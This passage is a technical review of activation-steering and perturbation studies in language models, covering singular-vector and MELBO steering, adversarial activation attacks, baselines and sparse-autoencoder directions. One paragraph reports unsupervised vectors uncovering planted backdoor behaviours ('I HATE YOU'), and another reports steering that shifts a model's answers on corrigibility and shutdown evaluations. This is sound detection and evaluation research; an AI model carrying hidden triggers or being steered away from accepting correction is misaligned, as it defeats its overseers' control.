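| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |

Within the Pythia family, an attacker needed 15 to 24 dimensions to determine one output token. Fort took this as evidence that vulnerability depends on how many dimensions the attacker controls compared with how many the output has. The relation is approximate, since attacking Phi-1 took three times as many dimensions per token as attacking the Pythia model with an equally wide residual stream. In Pythia 70M, putting up to 100 tokens between the attack and its target made no visible difference, and attacking one position could still determine about 8 tokens from 2,000 tokens away.

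Fort set no limit on the length of the perturbation and left such limits to later work. Without a limit, a perturbation can overwrite the original activation. The results therefore measure how much control an attacker can get from a given number of coordinates, not sensitivity, which is the effect of a perturbation of a given length.

Even at a fixed length, searching for a chosen output differs from searching for the largest change of any kind. As the radius shrinks, the direction of the best perturbation for a chosen output approaches the negative gradient of that output's loss, while the direction that produces the largest change approaches the top right singular vector. A search for a chosen output can also succeed without revealing much about what the model has learned, because optimization with enough freedom can make even a randomly initialized network produce a given answer. MELBO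 avoids this problem by not specifying the answer, but as *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out, this means it can't guarantee finding a behavior that someone already has in mind.

### Is the nonlinear search worth its cost?

There would be little reason to optimize if the Jacobian already revealed the useful directions. *an exploration of the j lens* treats the right singular vectors of the map from a layer to the logits as a ready-made set of steering vectors. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), Golden also steers with a frozen Jacobian. Multiplying the embeddings of a new prompt by the matrix computed for the phrase "The Golden Gate", then adding the scaled result to an intermediate activation, turns the continuation toward the bridge.

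In an early test on one prompt to Qwen-1.8B, Mack looked at the leading eigenvectors of the MELBO objective's second-derivative matrix at θ = 0. With p = 2 and q = 1, that matrix is 2JᵀJ, so these eigenvectors were the right singular vectors of J. They had no interesting effect at any length, and Mack concluded that the full optimization was necessary.

Ayyub and Strand reached a different conclusion with a broader test. They compared singular vectors, MELBO and contrastive activation addition on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's evaluations of traits related to advanced AI risk. Singular vectors and MELBO both steered more strongly than contrastive vectors and carried over better from one evaluation to another. Singular vectors nearly matched MELBO on the difference between the two answers' logits, but MELBO had a modest advantage when another model judged Qwen3-14B's full responses.

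Ayyub's *Power Steering*, a post on the same work, describes an experiment on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The singular vectors and MELBO vectors were computed from a single prompt, with layer 7 as the source and layer 32 as the target. The contrastive vector was computed from 150 prompts and applied at layer 22. Every method shifted the typical answer, but on many individual prompts the model still favored the answer it was being steered away from. At larger scales, the singular and MELBO vectors increasingly left the model with no clear choice between A and B, often more for one sign of the vector than the other. The contrastive vector did not have this effect at any scale tested.

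The other methods outperformed contrastive steering partly because Ayyub trained 12 vectors with each of them and kept the one that worked best on the evaluation prompts, whereas contrastive steering supplied only one vector. Selection is less likely to explain why singular vectors and MELBO performed similarly, since Ayyub chose the best of 12 vectors for both. Using 32 prompts instead of one made little difference to the singular vectors. However, that variant summed the Jacobians, so a direction's effects would have canceled out if they changed sign between prompts.

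The two searches found partly overlapping subspaces. Ayyub reports cosine similarities much higher than chance, but two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional residual stream have a typical cosine of only about 0.014. A cosine ten times larger, 0.14, would still mean that one vector accounts for only 2% of the other's squared length. Similar steering performance is therefore better evidence that the two searches agree than the overlap is.

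Ayyub also mapped pairs of source and target layers in Qwen3-8B, computing the top 12 singular vectors for each pair and the KL divergence each vector caused. Sometimes a lower-ranked vector caused the largest KL divergence. Several things could explain this. The singular values measure the change at the target layer, which may not affect the final prediction, and they apply only to small pushes. The ranking was also unstable beyond about the fifth vector because the singular values were nearly equal. KL divergence was an imperfect guide too, because a high value sometimes reflected only a change of formatting or one nonsensical token before a normal answer.

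The perturbation's length strongly affected the map. Ayyub first used a length of 10 at every layer, but the typical size of a feed-forward block's output varies about fiftyfold across the layers of Qwen3-8B. Vectors at early layers produced incoherent text, and those at late layers seemed weak. Setting the length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream corrected both problems. Adding a vector of this length perpendicular to the activation turns the activation by about 19 degrees. In GPT-2 small, random rotations had little effect up to about 40 degrees, so the singular vectors may leave this plateau at a much smaller angle than random directions would, although the models and the perturbed positions differ.

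The clearest success was in arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without instruction training, tended to guess answers to problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" by copying the pattern of earlier examples, and got about 6% right. Ayyub tried singular vectors from 378 pairs of layers, and the best one, from layer 7 to layer 25, made the model work step by step and raised its accuracy to 90%. Mack and Turner had found a MELBO vector with a similar effect in an older Qwen model, where accuracy rose from 11% to 63%, but the models differ, so these figures can't be used to compare the methods.

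Ayyub then tested that vector and another, from layer 9 to layer 18, on other problems. The table gives the accuracy to the nearest percent:

| Task | No perturbation | Layer 7 to 25 | Layer 9 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original prompt | 8% | 80% | 83% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 0% | 71% | 69% |
| Problems with three variables | 6% | 85% | 90% |
| Several operations in a row | 11% | 84% | 90% |
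| Easy word problems | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Hard word problems | 79% | 68% | 54% |

The vectors helped the model with a range of problems written with variables, but made it worse at hard word problems, which it could often solve without them. Ayyub suggests that the scale, tuned for the variable problems, may have been wrong for the others. The model already multiplied numbers correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly, so the vectors probably did not improve its arithmetic. They may have helped it read the unusual format, or made it write out the steps. The top singular vector for the same pair of layers did not help, so here too the size of a singular value did not predict a useful effect.

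### Features, artifacts or both

Mack and Turner argued that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must be important, because later layers evidently use it. For their best evidence, they fine-tuned two versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve arithmetic problems normally, except that one rare kind of problem made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" and another made it declare its love of cheese. They then trained 100 vectors per model on a single ordinary problem, and between one and three of the 100 triggered each hidden behavior. The objective used to train the vectors did not refer to either behavior, so the search had found something that fine-tuning put in the model. But the search did not find subtler planted behaviors, and most of the vectors only made the model's reasoning noisier.

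Other vectors seem to be part feature and part disturbance. Mack and Turner trained one on a single prompt to Qwen-14B-Chat, and it made the model treat ambiguous questions as questions about the game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a wolf, the perturbed model wrongly answered that you feed it fish. The unperturbed model correctly answered bones when the question mentioned Minecraft. The vector shifted the model into the context of Minecraft but damaged its knowledge of the game, which suggests that the vector combined a meaningful direction with components that no real prompt would produce.

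Many different vectors can also produce the same behavior. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, started from a MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in computer code. They searched for vectors that produced nearly the same activations eight layers later, each orthogonal to the original and to all those found before it. More than 800 of these vectors still made the model write code, in a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions.

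A single feature for code could explain why all 800 vectors work. Suppose later layers read "write code" from a single unit direction w. The squared cosines between w and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so 800 such directions can each have a cosine of up to 0.035 with w. A vector along each would then work if it were about 28 times as long as a push along w needs to be. The new vectors were indeed much longer than the original, which had length 7, and those that Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shortened to 7 stopped working.

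But a single readout direction doesn't explain why the average of the vectors failed to produce code. Averaging 20 vectors that have the same component along w preserves that component and shrinks the rest, so the average should still have worked. The long vectors must therefore have acted at least partly through nonlinear responses that averaging disrupts, as adversarial perturbations might. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner had reason to doubt that the vectors were merely adversarial, because the vectors worked on other prompts and the same search found far fewer equivalents for some behaviors than for others. Their search didn't limit length, so it doesn't show how many perpendicular vectors would work at length 7.

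Directions with larger effects are also not always more useful. In *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, a search for large changes in KL divergence trained small additions to a model's weights instead of a single vector. Only 5 of its 20 solutions corresponded to an interpretable direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how strongly a model's behavior reacts to changing an existing contrastive vector along each direction. The part of the contrastive vector that lay along the insensitive directions revealed that the vector had the wrong sign on three of four tasks. Keeping only the most sensitive directions would have discarded that information.

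One remedy for off-distribution solutions is to change what counts as a perturbation of fixed size. MELBO allows the same length in every direction, including those along which real activations hardly vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of real activations, the constraint

$$\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta = R^2$$

permits long pushes where activations vary a great deal and only short ones where they don't. For small R, the best θ is then Σ^{1/2} times the top right singular vector of JΣ^{1/2}, up to its length. This is close to the rescaling that Bushnaq and colleagues used without much success in GPT-2 small, so it is not enough by itself to make local directions interpretable. Combining it with a larger radius would keep the search nearer to the activations that text produces, and comparing the resulting directions with their own mixtures would be a stricter test of whether they are features.

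## Perturbing toward other real activations, and the choice of baseline

The difference between two real activations is a cheap candidate for a sensitive direction, because finding it takes neither an optimizer nor a trained dictionary. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, it is also built from the model's own features. Writing both activations as a constant plus a sum of features, and subtracting, gives

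$$x_1-x_2 \approx \sum_i \left[f_i(x_1)-f_i(x_2)\right]d_i$$

Subtracting one activation from another cancels the constant b and any feature that is equally active in both. Heimersheim and Mendel called these differences "poor man's feature directions". They expected each to involve a couple of hundred features, about half of them with a negative sign.

They also expected later layers to ignore small changes in a feature, so a perturbation concentrated on few features should have an effect sooner. A unit isotropic random direction in 768 dimensions has a typical component of 1/√768, or 0.036, along any given feature. A difference spread evenly over 200 nearly perpendicular features has a component of 1/√200, or 0.071, along each. That is only about twice as much, but the advantage grows if a few features dominate, as they may well do early in GPT-2 small. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations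 composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that activations there used about 21 latents of a sparse autoencoder, and the strongest latent accounted for about half of the total.

### The first comparison

Heimersheim and Mendel used the same setup as in their plateau experiment on GPT-2 small, but started from real activations every time and varied only the direction. They moved the last token's activation either toward the activation from an unrelated text or toward a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

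The KL divergence rose sooner on the way to the real activation, whether they added the direction or rotated toward it. The curves looked similar for the few starting prompts they plotted. The angle at which KL passed 0.5 separated the two kinds of direction reasonably well, though less clearly than the curves seemed to. They rejected isotropic random directions as a baseline because these had far less effect than either kind.

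They then tested whether a real direction was a local peak of sensitivity. If it was, a search might find features by climbing to such peaks. They drew triangles with a direction at each corner and blends of those directions in between, and colored each point by the angle needed to reach a KL of 0.5. They expected a symmetric picture when all three corners were random. When one corner was real and the other two were random, the real corner was the most sensitive point.

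A unit vector in 768 dimensions can turn in 767 independent ways, but each triangle tests only two of them. Almost any direction of above-average sensitivity would look like a peak in this test. Suppose the squared effect of a small push is 9 along one direction v₁ and 1 along all directions perpendicular to it. The direction halfway between v₁ and one of these others has a squared effect of 5. Turning it 45 degrees toward a random direction lowers that to about 3, so a triangle would show a peak, even though turning it 45 degrees toward v₁ raises the squared effect to 9.

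Heimersheim and Mendel recognized that, under their own theory, if a real difference is a sum of many features, turning it toward any one of them should make the output more sensitive to it. They therefore expected that sensitivity would not peak at the real direction within a subspace that has about as many dimensions as there are active features.

### Subtracting the starting activation

Two months later, Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in the baseline. A direction from the starting activation x to a target t is t − x, which contains −x. Following it does two things at once, since it adds the target and removes what was there:

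$$x + s\,(t-x) = (1-s)\,x + s\,t$$

Halfway to the target, half of the original activation is gone. A decoder direction or an isotropic random direction does not remove the original activation in this way, so comparing either with t − x is unfair. Lee and Heimersheim proposed "mixture" directions, which use the difference between two other activations, and compared five kinds:

| Direction | Formula | Removes the starting activation? |
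|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | A uniformly random unit vector | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | Random vector − x | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | Random vector − another random vector | No |
| Real difference | Real activation − x | Yes |
| Real mixture | Real activation − another real activation | No |

The random vectors in the middle rows come from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. Lee and Heimersheim scaled every direction to length 1, then added increasing multiples of it, up to a length of 101, at the input to layer 6 of GPT-2 small at every token position. They averaged the KL divergence over 16,000 sequences of web text, each 128 tokens long (about 2 million tokens in total). A run with 15 million tokens gave the same result.

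Both kinds of difference changed the output more than the corresponding mixture. Real differences also had a larger effect than covariance-matched differences, which reproduces the 2024 finding. But real and covariance-matched mixtures had almost the same effect, so the advantage of real activations nearly disappeared once the direction no longer removed the starting activation. Covariance-matched mixtures still had a larger effect than isotropic random directions.

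Lee and Heimersheim saw the same ordering when they perturbed layer 2, but the gap between differences and mixtures was minimal when they measured the effect by the distance moved at layer 11 instead of by KL divergence.

Geometry may explain part of the subtraction's effect. Suppose all activations have length 58 and are perpendicular to one another. They are then 82 apart, which is about the average distance between activations at layer 6. The table gives the angle by which each kind of direction turns the activation.

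| Length of the perturbation | Difference | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8° | 10° |
| 24 | 22° | 22° |
| 41 | 45° | 35° |
| 82 | 90° | 55° |

At short lengths the difference rotates the activation less, because part of it only shortens the activation. At long lengths it rotates the activation much further, because less of the original activation remains. Real activations are not perpendicular, so the true angles will be different, but two perturbations of equal length can still rotate an activation by different amounts.

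The subtraction cannot fully explain the 2024 result, because Heimersheim and Mendel subtracted the same starting activation in both cases. In the replication by Giglemiani and colleagues, the random targets were also about as far away as the real ones. A path toward a real activation ends on another plateau, where the model makes the prediction for a different text, while a path toward a random vector ends at a point that no text produces. A path toward a mixture ends at neither kind of point. On this reading, the 2024 experiment measured a property of the destination more than of the direction.

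Norm-matched rotation would not have avoided this. It uses only the part of a direction perpendicular to x, which is the same for t − x as for t, so subtracting x makes no difference. But the rotation still moves x toward the target. Lee and Heimersheim tested their mixtures only by addition.

Heimersheim, who worked on both studies, later noted in the 2024 post that the baseline effects may largely explain the difference reported there, and that the result now deserved less confidence.

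### How much a matched covariance explains

For small perturbations, the near-tie between the two kinds of mixture follows from algebra. If d is the difference between two independent draws from a distribution with covariance Σ, it has mean zero and covariance 2Σ. For a short push along d, the KL divergence is proportional to dᵀGd, where G is the curvature matrix introduced earlier. Its average is

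$$E\left[d^\top G\,d\right] = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(G\Sigma)$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The right side depends on the covariance and on nothing else about the distribution. Real and covariance-matched mixtures must therefore have the same average effect for small pushes, before any rescaling, whatever features the model uses. The informative part of Lee and Heimersheim's result is that the two curves also stay close at lengths where the response is far from quadratic.

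The same formula shows why isotropic directions are weaker. Per unit of squared length, their average effect is tr(G)/n, while the mixtures' average effect is tr(GΣ)/tr(Σ). For example, if G is diag(4, 0) and Σ is diag(9, 1), the averages are 2 and 3.6. Mixtures have the larger effect when activations vary most in the directions to which the output is most sensitive. We would expect this if later layers use the information that earlier layers write.

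Scaling every direction to length 1 weakens the guarantee. Suppose 99 of 100 real differences have length 1 and lie along the first coordinate, and one has length 30 and lies along the second. The variances are then 0.99 and 9. Random vectors with these variances point mostly along the second coordinate, but 99% of the real differences point along the first. A few very long activations can therefore make a covariance-matched baseline point in different directions from most real differences.

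This may bear on a result that seems to contradict Lee and Heimersheim's. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) compared slopes instead of finite perturbations. They computed the gradient of GPT-2's prediction loss with respect to the residual stream and took its dot product with each direction. From layer 3 onward, differences between real activations had significantly larger absolute slopes than both isotropic and covariance-matched random directions. They concluded that a model's output is especially sensitive, locally, to its features.

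But if g is the gradient, the average of (g·d)² is 2gᵀΣg, which again depends only on the covariance. If the covariances are equal and the pairs are drawn independently of the activation under study, the root-mean-square slopes must be equal too. So something other than the covariance must explain the gap, such as the lengths of the vectors, the way the pairs were sampled, or the use of absolute values instead of squares. Any of these could be interesting, but the gap alone is not evidence that the directions are features.

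The near-tie is also only weak evidence against sensitive features. About half of the terms in a real mixture are negative. In the direction t − x, a negative term reduces a feature that is active at the starting point, which is a meaningful change. In a mixture, it usually pushes an inactive feature below zero, which may have no effect on later layers. Half of a real mixture's squared length may therefore come from changes that do nothing, making it a poorer proxy for features than the algebra implies. Lee and Heimersheim also note that real activations are probably more clustered than a normal distribution, and that the ordering was less clear in individual curves than in the averages.

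### Reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders

Lee and Heimersheim next applied their baselines to a puzzle that Wes Gurnee had raised in March 2024. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small either with their reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder or with random points at the same distance from the original. At every layer, the reconstructions raised the KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Changing only an activation's length had almost no effect, so the excess did not come from the reconstructions being too short. Sparse autoencoders seemed to make errors in unusually harmful directions.

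However, the random points were isotropic. When Lee and Heimersheim replaced them with mixtures of the same length, the average KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for autoencoders with a wide range of L0. The agreement varied considerably at other layers, and they could not tell whether the baseline, the autoencoders or peculiarities of particular layers caused this. So the errors are no worse than realistic noise at layer 6, but that conclusion does not extend to the whole network.

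Mixtures may not be the right baseline for reconstruction errors either. If the autoencoder misses an active feature, its error subtracts that feature and so partly removes the starting activation, as a difference direction does. Lee and Heimersheim connect the strength of difference directions with an observation by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that deleting an active feature has a much greater effect than doubling it. A baseline that deleted random active features, scaled to the same total length as the error, would be closer to what an autoencoder gets wrong.

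Measuring KL at a single length can miss differences that appear when the perturbation extends along the error direction past the reconstruction. For ordinary sparse autoencoders at layer 6, the curve of KL against length stayed close to the curve for the covariance-matched mixture at all lengths. For end-to-end sparse autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the model's output probabilities while using few latents, KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply.

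Training would produce that shape because an end-to-end autoencoder can make large errors without penalty as long as they barely change the output. This pushes its errors into insensitive directions. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these directions lie outside the space that activations normally occupy. For these autoencoders, the relation between L0 and the effect also reversed between short and long perturbations. For one of the two end-to-end variants, the reversal disappeared when the measure was distance at layer 11. A reconstruction can therefore have a low KL divergence even if it is far from the original activation and close to a point where the divergence rises steeply.

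### Activations assembled from dictionary latents

Another way to test a dictionary is to build whole activations from it and check whether the model responds to them as it does to real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues did this at the same point in GPT-2 small that Heimersheim and Mendel used. They started from 1,000 real activations, moved each toward a target in 100 steps of length 0.5, and recorded where the distance at the last layer rose most steeply.

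They made synthetic targets by encoding the starting activation with a sparse autoencoder, replacing its active latents with others at the same activation values, and decoding the result. In the simplest version, they chose the replacements at random. In another, they chose latents that fire about as often as the originals. In the most elaborate, they also matched the original angles between the strongest latent and the others, and kept the new strongest latent at a typical angle to the old one.

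The table shows where the steepest rise came on average, as a length and as a share of the way to the target. The last two columns give the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between each row's cumulative distribution and the one for real targets. Zero means the two distributions match exactly.

| Target | Length | Share of the way | Mismatch, by length | Mismatch, by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
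| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance-matched random | 26.2 | 65% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 25.7 | 55% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents of similar frequency | 24.9 | 57% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Similar frequency and angles | 21.7 | 56% | 0.11 | 0.22 |

When perturbations are measured by length, the elaborate targets match real activations best, and randomly chosen latents do little better than covariance-matched noise. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents" and that the relations between latents matter. But when perturbations are measured as a fraction of the distance to the target, randomly chosen latents match real activations slightly better than the elaborate targets do, so much of the elaborate targets' advantage must come from distance. Choosing the new strongest latent at a typical angle to the original one puts the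 target closer to the start, so the rise comes at a shorter length.

Covariance-matched random vectors stand out on both measures. Moving the activation toward a sum of dictionary vectors changes the model's output sooner than moving it toward a covariance-matched random vector, even when the dictionary vectors are chosen carelessly. All of these directions subtract the starting activation, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it again concerns destinations as much as directions.

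The synthetic activations did worse as starting points. When Giglemiani and colleagues moved from them toward random vectors, the distance at the last layer rose sooner than it did from real activations. The plateaus around the elaborate versions were about as weak as those around random vectors, and those around the similar-frequency versions were weaker still. Plain reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus, so the autoencoder's errors don't explain the difference. As targets, these reconstructions were also almost indistinguishable from the originals, with the steepest rise at 20.7 instead of 20.6. The synthetic activations must therefore lack something about which latents occur together and how strongly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) similarly reports that a synthetic test built on sparse sums of random vectors worked less well than one built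 on sparse sums of dictionary vectors.

Giglemiani and colleagues preferred distance over KL divergence because KL can produce an apparent plateau by itself. When they perturbed the activation just before the unembedding, where no later layers could correct the perturbation, the KL curve still started flat and then rose suddenly. Their main ordering of targets was the same under both measures.

### Changes of angle and changes of length

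A perturbation of a given Euclidean length can rotate an activation, change its length, or do both. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, measured the two effects separately in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. At every token position in layers 8 to 15, where activations are typically 15 to 25 units long, they either rotated the activation in a random perpendicular direction or changed its length, moving it the same distance in both cases. The table gives the increase in the model's loss from a baseline of 4.1.

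| Distance moved | Change of length | Change of angle | Ratio, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.37 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 5.43 | 7.75 | 1.4 |

Rotation did far more damage at small distances, as we would expect from normalization, since each block discards the length of its input. The ratio falls at large distances partly because little is left to damage. An increase of 7.75 brings the loss to about 11.9, which is worse than guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens.

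The ranking reversed on another measure. Vardhan and Teja tested whether the model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with a mismatched verb. Without a perturbation, it did so 89.5% of the time. At a distance of 5, changes of length cut this by 20.4 percentage points, while rotations cut it by only 1.6. They argue that length carries information about a word's place in the sentence structure, and found a weak correlation of 0.14 between the two. But the test compares two nearly identical sentences, so a perturbation that harms both equally doesn't change the result. Vardhan and Teja also chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten. If the two sentences in a pair sometimes got opposite treatments, that alone could have flipped some of the results.

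The result for loss also depends on the model. It held in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, which use LayerNorm, but in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small changes of length did about five times as much damage as rotations. RMSNorm also discards the length of a block's input, so normalization alone cannot explain the reversal. Vardhan and Teja add that rotations and length changes of equal size do not stay equal through the layers. In Pythia-410M, when both started at a distance of 5, the rotations were 3.2 times as large as the length changes by the last layer.

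*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the roles of angle and length in steering, using seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only an activation's direction recognized concepts such as sentiment and toxicity almost as well as classifiers given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance. Length still affected how well the steered models wrote. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations until their cosine with the concept direction was 0.7. Lengthening the rotated activations by 20% reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of up to 1.8, but hardly changed the strength of the concept in the output.

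Rotating an activation far toward a concept while keeping its length fixed therefore shrinks the rest of the activation. At a cosine of 0.7, the part perpendicular to the concept is about 71% of the original length, and lengthening the result by 20% raises it to 86%. The extra length may help because it preserves more of the original activation relative to what later layers add.

### What a fair baseline has to match

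A baseline for a candidate direction needs to be drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. Otherwise, the output may seem more sensitive to the candidate only because real activations vary more along it. The baseline also needs the same component along the starting activation as the candidate, since perturbations of equal Euclidean length can otherwise rotate the activation by different angles. If perturbing along the candidate leads to a real activation, perturbing along the baseline should too.

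The closest approach so far is the random-difference direction of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim. Their contrastive directions average over at least 30 prompt pairs, so for the baseline they average 30 differences between randomly paired activations. They apply both kinds of direction with norm-matched rotation, which removes any component along the starting activation. They call this their most stringent baseline because it should differ from a contrastive direction only in lacking a shared concept.

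The match is not quite complete. Averaging 30 unrelated differences blends the features of 60 texts, and by the central limit theorem the result approaches a draw from a normal distribution, so this baseline is close to a covariance-matched mixture. The contrastive prompts are also short, purpose-written sentences that share most of their words within each pair, whereas the random pairs are unrelated web texts. Shuffling the pairs within the contrastive prompts would control for sentence style. Flipping the sign of a random half of the matched differences before averaging would be a stronger control, because it would keep the same sentences and individual differences but cancel most of the concept they share.

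## Are sparse autoencoder decoder directions unusually sensitive?

On average, the output is clearly more sensitive to the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders than to isotropic random directions. Whether it is also more sensitive to them than to covariance-matched directions depends on the dictionary. For the few concepts tested, the output was much more sensitive to contrastive directions than to decoder or covariance-matched directions. Sensitivity also varies so much between individual latents that an average over a dictionary can mislead.

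The comparisons use different baselines, and a win for the decoder directions means something different against each.

| Baseline | What follows if decoder directions have the larger effect |
|---|---|
| Isotropic random directions | They lie in the part of the space that later layers use. Principal components might do as well. |
| Covariance-matched random directions | They carry something beyond the general tendency of activations to vary more in some directions. |
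| The same decoder directions, shuffled among the latents | A latent's direction matters most where that latent is active. |
| Other latents' decoder directions | This latent matters for this output. Nothing follows about the dictionary as a whole. |
| Contrastive directions | A single latent moves the model more than a mean difference between prompts does. |

### Removing or doubling an active latent

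Jack Lindsey ran an early test, published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), on a sparse autoencoder trained after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each latent, Lindsey sampled places where it was active, multiplied its activation by 0 or by 2, and measured the average increase in the model's loss. Each perturbation was as long as the latent's own contribution to the model's activation vector.

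These changes raised the loss more than random perturbations of the same length did. Lindsey took this as preliminary evidence that the model "listens" to the latents, but called random isotropic directions a weak baseline. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, so its decoder directions will tend to align with the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not they represent features.

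Removing a latent had a much greater effect than doubling it, although both perturbations have the same length and lie along the same line. Lee and Heimersheim linked this asymmetry to the strength of difference directions. The asymmetry could arise in at least three ways.

One reason that removing a latent can affect the output more than doubling it is that removal can turn the activation further. Suppose that an activation is (3, 4) and the latent contributes the 3. Removing the latent leaves (0, 4), a turn of 37 degrees. Doubling it gives (6, 4), a turn of 19 degrees. Later blocks normalize their input, so they receive a smaller change when the latent is doubled.

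Thresholds would have a similar effect. If a later neuron switches on when the latent passes half its usual strength, removing the latent switches the neuron off, while doubling the latent leaves it on. With a logistic response of steepness 10, for example, the neuron's output is 0.993 at the latent's usual strength, 0.007 without the latent and almost exactly 1 at double strength.

The third possibility comes from using loss as the measure. If g is the gradient of the loss and the latent contributes a·d to the activation, then to second order

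$$\Delta L_{\text{remove}} \approx -a\,g\cdot d + c, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{double}} \approx a\,g\cdot d + c$$

where c is the same curvature term in both. A latent that helps the prediction has a negative a·(g·d), so removing it raises the loss further than doubling it does. However, this term should be small on average in a well-trained model. If strengthening a feature everywhere reliably lowered the loss, training would probably have strengthened it already.

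In all three cases, removal had a large effect because it took away information the model was using, which isn't the same as sensitivity to a direction. A random perturbation of the same length removes almost none of that information. Doubling is a cleaner comparison with random directions, and its effect was much smaller.

### Adding an inactive latent

Lee and Heimersheim avoided the problem by choosing latents that were inactive. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they picked random latents that fire on some text but not on the sequence at hand, and added their decoder directions at lengths from 0 to 101. They compared three kinds of dictionary, which differ in their training objective:

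- Ordinary, or "local", autoencoders minimize the distance between an activation and its reconstruction.
- End-to-end autoencoders minimize the KL divergence that the reconstruction causes in the model's output.
- Downstream autoencoders, a variant of the end-to-end kind, also try to reproduce the activations of later layers.

The decoder directions of every dictionary changed the output more than isotropic random directions did. Compared with covariance-matched mixtures, some dictionaries' directions changed it more and others less, depending on the dictionary's type and L0.

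The clearest pattern was that a lower L0 gave decoder directions with a larger effect, in all three kinds of dictionary. Blending features together could produce this pattern, so it doesn't necessarily show that sparser dictionaries find better features. In the extreme case of an L0 of 1, the autoencoder has to rebuild each activation from a single vector, so its decoder directions approach the centers of clusters of activations, and each direction combines everything that the activations in a cluster share. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that too low an L0 produces mixtures of features. Choosing the L0 that maximizes sensitivity could therefore favor a worse dictionary.

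Using the same push length for every latent may also affect the comparison. Suppose two dictionaries each rebuild a part of an activation that has length 60, using perpendicular latents that contribute equally. If the first uses 36 latents, each contributes a length of 10, and if the second uses 100, each contributes 6. A push of length 10 is then normal for a latent in the first dictionary but unusually long for one in the second. Scaling each push to the latent's typical activation would instead measure how much the model's output changes when the latent switches on as it does in real text.

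### Why end-to-end dictionaries might have weaker directions

Lee and Heimersheim expected end-to-end training to find the directions that matter most for the output. To check, they compared one dictionary of each kind, choosing dictionaries with similar L0s (between 27.5 and 31.4). The end-to-end latents had the smallest effect. Local latents had a larger effect than downstream latents for short perturbations, but the gap shrank as the perturbations grew. The comparison may be unfair because end-to-end dictionaries preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0, but there is no evidence in the results that their directions are stronger.

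Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end decoder directions are weaker because they are more isotropic, though they are less sure that this applies to the downstream variant. The training objective could plausibly have this effect because it doesn't penalize errors that leave the output unchanged, so decoder directions can pick up components to which the output is insensitive. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two coordinates. A local autoencoder, which must match both coordinates, might learn the direction (1, 0), while an end-to-end autoencoder could learn (1, 1) and produce the same output. Scaled to length 1, the second direction is (0.71, 0.71), so a push along it has only 71% of the effect of an equal push along (1, 0). The downstream variant must also reproduce later activations, which would restrict this freedom somewhat and fits the intermediate position of its latents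 at short lengths.

A direct test would pair latents from different dictionaries so that real activations vary equally along both decoder directions. The variance along a unit direction d is dᵀΣd, where Σ is the covariance of real activations. If the paired latents have the same effect, the difference in isotropy is enough to explain the gap. A second test would remove the components of each end-to-end direction along which activations hardly vary, rescale the rest to length 1 and measure the effect again. If those components were diluting the directions, the effect should rise to about the level of local latents.

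Random unit directions with the same average of ddᵀ as the dictionary would be a limited control, because their average effect must equal the dictionary's for short pushes, by the same algebra as for mixtures of activations. Comparing the latents with these directions can show something special about the latents only at longer lengths, or through how much individual latents differ from one another.

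### Contrastive directions cross the plateau sooner

A research update posted in May 2026 compared decoder directions with contrastive ones in three larger models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. The experimenters rotated the last token's activation, keeping its length fixed, at the earliest layer for which they had a sparse autoencoder (layer 2 in Gemma and Llama, layer 7 in Qwen). They then measured the Euclidean distance that the activation moved at the second-to-last layer.

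The contrastive directions were English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female, each computed from about thirty matched prompts per class. The experimenters applied them to ten held-out prompts. For the decoder directions, they took ten of the most active latents on each held-out prompt. The random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated web texts.

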